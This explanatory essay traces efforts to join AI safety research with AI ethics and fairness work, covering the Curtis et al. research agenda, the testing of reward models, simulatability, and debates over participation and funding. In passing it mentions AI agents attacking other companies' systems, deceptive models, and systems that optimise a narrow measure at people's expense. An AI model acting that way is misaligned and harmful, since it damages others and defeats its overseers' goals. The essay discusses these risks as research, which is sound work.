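In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large models and planned an AI safety summit. That year the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published a short article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* It pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They wanted to change how people do safety research, not replace it.

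Lazar then helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023, which brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that participants disagreed about basic terms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected that work on "alignment" assumes people all want the same things, when they disagree about what they want. Mark Riedl proposed training models to follow the norms of whichever community they are dealing with, for example by learning from stories. When the audience asked who in that community would decide its norms, he had no technical answer.

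The most detailed plan, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), contains 15 proposals. It grew mainly out of discussions at another 2023 workshop, at Berkeley.

| Aim | Proposed research |
|---|---|
| Governing AI | Ways to combine people's preferences; liability rules; experiments on public deliberation; democratic decisions across borders; feedback from affected groups before release; support for whistleblowers; designs that let people review each part of a system |
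| Understanding AI systems | Interpretability; accidents in their social setting; public understanding; tests of risks and dangerous capabilities; tests of the reward models used in training |
| Improving social effects | Surveys of people's experiences with social media and chatbots; tools to reduce polarisation; ways to prevent manipulation |

The 14 authors include people from the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, and from the AI & Democracy Foundation. They acknowledge that their backgrounds do not represent the full range of social concerns, and they ask for help from experts in social justice, law and international governance. The agenda is therefore better understood as an extension of safety research than as an agreement between two equal sides. They also left out proposals that required no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies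 are structured. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but many critics want those changes.

### Two of the proposals in detail

The proposal on reward models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model.

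Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with comparisons held back from training. Curtis and colleagues object that this check does not account for conflicts between the people who made the comparisons. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a blunt answer about an illness and 30% always prefer a gentle one. A reward model that always favours the blunt answer agrees with 70% of the held-back comparisons, and no reward model that sees only the answers can do better. A chatbot trained with this reward model may then be blunt every time and never give the other 30% the answer they prefer.

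They propose more direct tests. If a developer wants a reward model to favour honesty, testers should check that it does. Its scores should stay the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning, and strange strings of text should not get high scores. Developers would also have to decide which preferences to ignore, such as one person's wishes about how others behave. Outsiders can rarely run these tests, because companies keep most reward models secret.

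The proposal on interpretability concerns methods for explaining how a model reaches its output. Researchers often ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately describes what the model does. Curtis and colleagues also want to test the people who read the explanation. One of their measures is *simulatability*, or how well readers can predict what the model will do when the input changes.

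For example, a lender's model might refuse an applicant, with her income given as the reason. A tester could ask her whether the model would accept her if she earned £5,000 more, then run the model to check her answer. A safety researcher could use the same test by asking an engineer to predict whether an agent will request permission before deleting a file. The method is therefore useful in both fields, and it adds a human interaction evaluation to work that researchers could otherwise do without users.

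### Arguments from inside safety research

Fear of catastrophe can also lead to a sociotechnical view. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote the agenda, argues that aligning models is not enough to secure safety, because safety is costly and a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it.

Suppose a company could spend £10 million on checks that would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the world £5 billion, but the company would lose only £100 million. The checks are worth £50 million to the world but only £1 million to the company, so the company has a financial reason to skip them even if they work.

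If a court would hold the company liable for £1 billion of the damage, the checks would be worth £10 million to it, which covers their cost. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so for the largest disasters a rule that applies before release would work better than a lawsuit afterwards. Someone can accept the practical claim on these grounds without accepting the conceptual claim or sharing the critics' concern with fairness. The argument does not show how often companies skip checks that work.

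Krueger's earlier work had a narrower scope. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger set out research directions for preventing human extinction and said that they neglected many other safety and social issues.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a more mathematical argument at Stanford, based on work with Simon Zhuang. They considered a system that optimises a measure covering only some of the things a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, the system keeps sacrificing whatever the measure leaves out, and the person's losses can grow without limit. Hadfield-Menell then extended the argument to many people who care about different things. If a recommender system leaves one group's concerns out of its measure, that group eventually ends up worse off than before the optimisation.

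A standard reason for fearing misaligned AI is therefore also a reason to involve more people in its design. The audience pointed out that the result assumes people's concerns are independent. An excluded group may still benefit if it wants the same thing as everyone else, such as pages that load quickly.

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best definition of the field draws no sharp line between catastrophic risks and other risks. Under this definition, someone who audits a hiring tool is already doing safety research, but the new label does not change how they do the audit.

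### New methods or new vocabulary

Some methods have moved between the fields. The clearest example is STPA, which Shalaleh Rismani presented at Stanford and Simon Mylius later applied to the control of AI agents, a typical concern of safety researchers. The three-layer framework by Weidinger and colleagues, published shortly before the workshop, also drew on both fields.

Two projects applied participatory methods to model training. Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with people from four groups that are marginalised in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a chatbot, which differed in important ways from rules that developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a model and propose their own. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's.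 The two performed equally well on general tasks, and the model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

These projects changed who writes the rules, not just the vocabulary. But the developers still chose whom to invite and how to turn the participants' answers into rules, and those rules changed only the model.

The best evidence on the fields as a whole comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The wording of the two groups has become more similar over the years, and safety papers have moved towards ethics papers more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent change may come from AI writing tools that make all papers sound alike.

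The two fields still differ more in their methods. Participatory methods appeared only in the ethics papers, while safety papers relied on techniques such as tracing a model's internal circuits or monitoring its written reasoning. Even when both fields study the same risk, their goals often differ. Ethics researchers who study explanations ask whether a person can use them to challenge a decision, while safety researchers mostly want to understand and control the model.

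This suggests that the vocabulary has converged more than the methods, but the evidence is limited. A paper's abstract may omit how the researchers involved users, and one person classified all the papers. The collection also ends in July 2025, six months after the date on the Curtis agenda, so it ends too early to show whether anyone took up the agenda's proposals.

### Objections from both fields

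Safety researchers who expect dangerous systems soon can object that joining the two fields spreads too few people over too many problems. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something an engineer can build. Some proposals in the agenda are open to the first objection. A chatbot that moderates political discussions might reduce polarisation, but it would not stop an agent from attacking another company's systems. Better tests of reward models could help with both bias and misaligned agents.

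The objection also applies more strongly to funding than to researchers. Someone who surveys teenagers about social media would probably not otherwise study deceptive models, but a grant could pay for either project. The objection is the distraction argument in reverse, and for both arguments, nobody has shown that one kind of work displaced the other.

Critics of AI safety have a different reason to refuse. Some, such as Kroll and colleagues, reject the idea that AI is an existential danger, so a shared agenda would require them to let a project whose premise they dispute use their language. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields share conferences without debating their differences, people may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. Curtis and colleagues also worry about "democracy washing" and want public deliberation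 to have real power over decisions. Anthropic's participants had no such power, since they voted on principles but not on whether to release a model. Some participants at Stanford doubted that private companies should run democratic exercises.

The critics' worry also applies to one of Roytburg and Miller's proposals for uniting the fields, a shared benchmark that would require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups equally. The benchmark would measure fairness in the model alone, which is the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described. Roytburg and Miller also propose that conferences use review panels drawn from both fields. These panels might do more to change methods, because a safety paper that mentions affected communities would have to satisfy a reviewer who studies them.
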